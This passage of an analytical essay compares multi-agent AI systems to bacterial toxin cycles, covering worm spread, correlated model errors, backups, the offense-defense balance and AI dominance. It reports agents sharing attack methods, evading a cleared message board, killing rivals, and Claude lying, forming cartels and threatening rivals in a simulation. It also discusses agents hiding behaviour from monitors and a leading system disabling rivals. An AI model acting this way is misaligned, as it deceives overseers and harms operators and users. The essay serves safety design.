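In the colicin cycle, sensitive cells survive because resistant cells grow more slowly. Software has no close equivalent to this growth penalty. Finding a flaw in a program may take weeks of expert work, but copying the finished attack or the patch takes almost none. Guan and colleagues' worm ran its language model on the machines it had captured, so the attacker paid nothing extra for each new infection.

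A patch may slow a program slightly or break something else, but usually not enough for unpatched agents to outcompete patched ones, so one of the three steps in the cycle is missing. Memory also removes cycles, as it did among the Core War champions that had to beat every earlier opponent.

Designers should probably not try to restore this part of the cycle, since that would mean deliberately making defences use more resources. If every agent has an effective defence that uses few resources, attacks fail and the cycle is unnecessary. Whether the agents then persist depends on how they compete for work and resources.

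Making attacks expensive is more promising. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten agents bet on the answers to quiz questions in a market where each purchase raises the price of the next. In one test, eight agents had instructions to bet against the truth, and the market favoured the right answer 55% of the time. When these hostile agents followed a rule to skip bets against a strong consensus, they declined about 45% of their trades and accuracy rose to 77%.

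The researchers wrote that rule themselves, so the test doesn't show that hostile agents would hold back on their own. It does suggest that an attacker that tracks its resource use might hold back if each further attack used more resources. A shared server could do something similar by making each further deletion or account lock use up more of an agent's allowance.

### Speed

Bacteria have time to respond to an invasion because the invasion advances through cell growth and death. Software agents can act faster than people can check their actions, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as a separate risk factor.

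*AgentWorm* (2026) estimates how far a harmful message could spread among language-model agents that contact one another. The infected share settles at

1 − (cleaning rate / spreading rate),

which has the same form as the patch equation for bacteria. With five contacts per agent in each cycle, the infection persists in 37 to 58% of agents, depending on the model, even if operators clean half of the infected agents every cycle.

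In this model the spreading rate is ln(1 + contacts × chance that a contact infects). From this we can estimate that operators would have to clean between about two thirds and four fifths of infected agents per cycle to end the outbreak. They could also end it for every model in the study by continuing to clean half and cutting each agent's contacts from five to one. Both estimates assume that agents mix evenly and gain no immunity, so a patch that makes agents immune could work better than either approach.

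Delays would slow the spread of attacks, but they can also hold up defences. When the WannaCry worm struck in 2017, a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for months, but many machines still didn't have it. Guan and colleagues' worm used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after its language model was trained. An organisation might therefore let security fixes travel quickly and delay everything else.

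The fast route is also dangerous, because a bad update would reach every agent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends tracking shared models, prompts, tools and data sources as carefully as the agents themselves, and independently reviewing any change. Releasing each update to a few agents first would further limit the damage, but would leave the others exposed for longer.

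### Copies that fail together

Copies of a model start with the same weaknesses, whereas a mutation that makes one bacterium vulnerable doesn't give its neighbours the same weakness. The copies also tend to make the same choices. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Begin and colleagues measured what this does to a group's judgement. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, then *N* agents are worth about

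*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies of a small Llama model had a correlation of about 0.70, which made them worth 1.4 independent agents. Between different models the correlation was about 0.40, making ten agents worth 2.2. Adding agents soon stops helping, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. That limit is about 1.4 for the copies and 2.5 for the mixture.

Training on human preferences, which teaches a model to favour answers people like, was part of the cause. In one pair of otherwise matched models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the errors look more alike than they would on other topics.

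Buying models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models in 64 trading scenarios. It also found that more capable models behaved more alike, but it found no clear effect of sharing a developer. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both results suggest that different companies' models will become more alike as they improve.

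Another option is to tell copies to behave differently. Begin and colleagues gave ten agents distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. But *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models were far worse than people at choosing different actions when the game rewarded it, though far better at choosing the same one.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring independence directly for each pair of systems. If one model writes a certain flaw into 10% of programs and a second misses 10% of such flaws in general, then 1% of programs should contain an undetected flaw if the two fail independently. If 4% do, the two fail together four times as often as independence predicts. Human programmers also make the same mistakes as one another. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 independently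 written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Ghanem argues that conventional software tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of flaw they cover, because they don't learn from the same data.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is still little evidence from systems in real use. But the laboratory results are consistent enough that it would be unwise to treat copies of a model as independent chances of survival.

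### One hundred servers

If agents run on 100 separate servers, and each server has an independent 10% chance of failing in any month, about ten servers fail in a typical month. The chance of losing more than 20 in a month is about 0.08%, and the chance of losing all 100 is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

If every server instead has the same flaw, with a 10% chance each month that an attacker exploits it everywhere, an average of ten servers still fail per month. But they now all fail together, and the chance of at least one total failure over a year is 72%.

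An operator might instead run five different models on 20 servers each, where each model has its own flaw and its own 10% risk.

| Arrangement | Average monthly loss | Chance of losing more than 20 | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | 0.08% | practically zero |
| Five models, separate flaws | 10 | 8% | 0.001% |
| One shared flaw | 10 | 10% | 10% |

Using five models almost eliminates the risk of total failure but hardly changes the risk of losing more than 20 servers. It therefore helps enormously if a single surviving server can restore the others, but very little if the service needs 80 working servers.

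The gain also depends on the models' flaws being independent. At least one of the five models fails in 41% of months. If one in ten of those failures spread to all the other models, the chance of total failure would be about 4% a month, some 4,000 times the figure in the table. An attacker like Guan and colleagues' worm makes such spread more likely because it can look for a different weakness in each target. Their test network contained Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, a mixture that would have stopped many older worms.

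An agent that releases a weapon exploiting a flaw in its own model may disable its own copies, which share the flaw, much as a bacterial strain without immunity to its own toxin can kill its own cells. That risk would discourage an attacker that cares about its copies, but only until it has patched them.

### Death and restoration

Restoring an agent from a backup is similar to recolonisation from a refuge, except that no survivor has to migrate. It could even stabilise a cycle, as frequent mutation does in the model by Szolnoki and colleagues. Bacteria seldom mutate often enough for this, but an operator could easily restore agents that often. The agents would then coexist only as long as the operator kept replacing those that lost.

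A backup is a refuge only if attackers can't reach it. An agent with permission to delete its rival's files may also be able to delete the copies, so the backup needs a separate account that no agent controls. Restoring an old copy also restores its flaws, so these have to be fixed before the copy is used. Restarting a device infected with Mirai, for example, removed the malware but left the device open to reinfection.

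Restarts also help attackers. OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson argues that repeated clearing favours the groups with the most persistent and best-hidden goals, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant cells behind. One recovery is weak evidence for such a trend, but it shows that a hostile group may survive the deletion of its records.

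Agents that share an allowance of computing time or outside requests, like the Mythos 5 agents that killed one another, can gain from a rival's death. Operators can remove this incentive by giving each agent its own fixed allowance that expires when the agent stops. This is probably the easiest to implement of the design choices discussed here, and it doesn't rely on the agents choosing to spare one another.

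### Agents that learn, talk and ask for help

Bacterial types change slowly, through mutation and selection, while an agent can change its behaviour after reading one message. In the Hugging Face incident, agents shared attack methods, and some reasoned that they should continue because others were already doing so. Anderson thinks failures of this kind could spread quickly among copies, either from agent to agent or from something in the environment that affects them all.

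It is unclear how much the agents influenced one another in that case. They were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so many may have needed little persuasion. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals.

Agents can also end fights by communicating, as in the Mythos 5 truces, and they can ask a human to intervene. But one agent's knowledge does not always reach the rest. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong one. Each agent also had private facts, which together showed the right choice. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17 to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that alone notices a danger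 could easily fail to convince its group.

Training agents to avoid one problem can worsen another. OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to the group, which helps cooperation but also makes collusion easier. Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, and Claude then lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. The behaviour disappeared in a later model after Anthropic removed both that training and some business training, so it is unclear which caused it.

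Anderson sees no simple way to prevent both conflict and collusion. If hidden behaviour still earns rewards, adding an AI monitor may only teach agents to hide what they are doing. Anderson recommends using a monitor from a different family of models, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor. This should help, but it probably won't be enough because capable models are becoming more similar. Keeping the agents' messages in ordinary language where people can read them would make secret agreements harder while still letting the agents make peace.

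### Does defence keep up with attack?

All these designs assume that defenders have time to build them. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that they usually do. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overrun the internet. War deaths per head show no long-term trend between 1400 and 2013, despite the move from swords to aircraft. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend themselves, so a technology that favours attack or defence affects everyone in much the same way.

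A later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds an economic argument. If drones worth $10,000 could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies would buy any effective defence that cost less than the carriers were worth. The essay argues that forecasters wrongly predict disaster when they project one side's progress but assume the other side won't change, as they did when they predicted that oil would run out.

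Critics point out that war deaths depend on much besides weapons, and that castles, cannons and machine guns did shift the advantage between attack and defence in their time. Wei Dai replied that someone who wants to destroy the world has nothing to defend. The writer Gwern added that the historical record can't rule out feasible weapons that few people have yet had a reason to build.

Another reader raised the problem of fixed delays. If people need two days to approve a repair, the delay hardly matters when an attack takes 30 days to spread, but the repair comes too late when the attack takes an hour. This seems the most serious objection for software agents, because the attacker gains even if both sides speed up equally.

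Greater resources can also help attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe reach this conclusion from simple models of invasions and cyberattacks in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* As an illustration, suppose that attacker and defender each find a share *q* of the flaws in a program, independently of one another. The attacker then has sole knowledge of a share *q* × (1 − *q*):

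- 1% of flaws when each side finds 1%;
- 25% when each finds half;
- 9% when each finds 90%.

Cheap AI that searches for flaws would make a program less safe at first and safer later, if the program survives the period in between. Using the same model as the attacker could even help the defender here, who would tend to find the same flaws and could repair them before release.

A reply to the equilibrium essay draws on ecology to predict that balance will fail when attackers improve faster than defenders can adapt, or become powerful relative to their surroundings. Foxes rarely eat every rabbit, partly because foxes starve when rabbits are scarce and partly because habitats are large and offer places to hide. But in a sealed jar of plants and insects, local extinctions are common.

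The colicin experiments support the point about hiding places, since sensitive cells survived where killers had not yet arrived. They also suggest that coexistence is harder for software agents than for foxes and rabbits, because agents that attack one another seldom need their victims as food, so a scarcity of victims doesn't stop them. Tabarrok's argument makes it likely that defenders will respond, but it doesn't guarantee that every type will survive until then.

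### When one system could dominate

Philosophers call the question of whether one AI system or several will end up in control the polarity problem. One model of it reduces the answer to three lengths of time. The leading system succeeds in disabling a rival if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself, and lag is how far behind the rival started. If an attack takes ten days to prepare and a defence takes six, a rival three days behind is ready on day nine and survives. A rival five days behind is ready on day 11 and loses.

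In the model, the leader wins whenever its rivals lag by more than the attack time, however good their defences are. Rivals are safer if no system knows whether it is ahead, because a system that may be behind has more reason to defend itself. Having more rivals also makes the leader less likely to win, because it must defeat them all. If it has a 90% chance of beating each of nine rivals and the outcomes are independent, it beats all nine only 39% of the time, but if all nine share one flaw, its chance of beating them all is still 90%.

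Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks that several competing systems are the more likely outcome because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware limits how fast a system can grow, and the leading developers are close together. In the model, this means lags will be short. That is a reasonable argument against an early monopoly, but a short lag protects a rival only if attacks take longer than the lag. Successful attacks are also permanent in the model, so a backup that the leader couldn't reach would change the conclusion.

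The balance between attack and defence may differ by field. One assessment of AI-assisted conflict rates biology as strongly favouring attack and computer security as moderately favouring it. It rates the balance as unclear for mass persuasion and dependent on circumstances for physical defence. These ratings are openly speculative. Its more useful point is that layers of imperfect protection add up only if an attacker has to get through all of them. If winning in one field, such as biology, is enough to take control, strong defences in the others don't help. Systems that defend people would also have to obey the law, which their opponents could ignore.

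### Would coexistence protect people?

Several rival systems might be safer for people than one. Suppose each advanced AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. With a single system in control, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. With ten systems, there is a 65% chance that at least one shares those values, and it could bargain on people's behalf or join an alliance.

The chance that at least one of the ten systems shares human values is 65% only if the systems are independent. If they all descend from the same model or the same flawed training method, probably either all or none of them will share human values, and the chance falls towards 10%. A single friendly system would also help only if it were strong enough to affect the outcome.

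Rivalry has its own dangers. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A strong advantage for defence gives the best result, because the states need few weapons to keep the peace. A moderate advantage for attack gives the worst, because deterrence requires large arsenals and any wars are long and destructive. If AI systems were in that position, they might coexist for years while using resources that people need.

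Peace among AI systems would not determine how they treat people either. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the usual explanations of war to conflict between AI systems and people. Each side would find it hard to judge the other's strength and to trust the other to keep an agreement, even if the AI systems got along with one another.

People can also suffer when agents neither fight nor intend harm. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with AI traders. When the traders had accurate information, a larger share of AI traders brought prices closer to the true value. When they all received the same false commentary, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as when the traders acted at random. The AI traders survived in both cases, but their shared error would have hurt anyone who relied on the prices.

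Protecting people therefore needs its own measures. Ghanem argues that even where machines check machines well, people must keep three powers: deciding what a system is supposed to do, answering for its actions, and stopping it. The power to stop it conflicts with the case for separation, because a switch that stops every agent at once is a shared weakness. An attacker who captured it could do in a moment what would otherwise take 100 separate attacks. Giving each group of agents its own switch, held by different people, reduces that risk but makes stopping them all slower.
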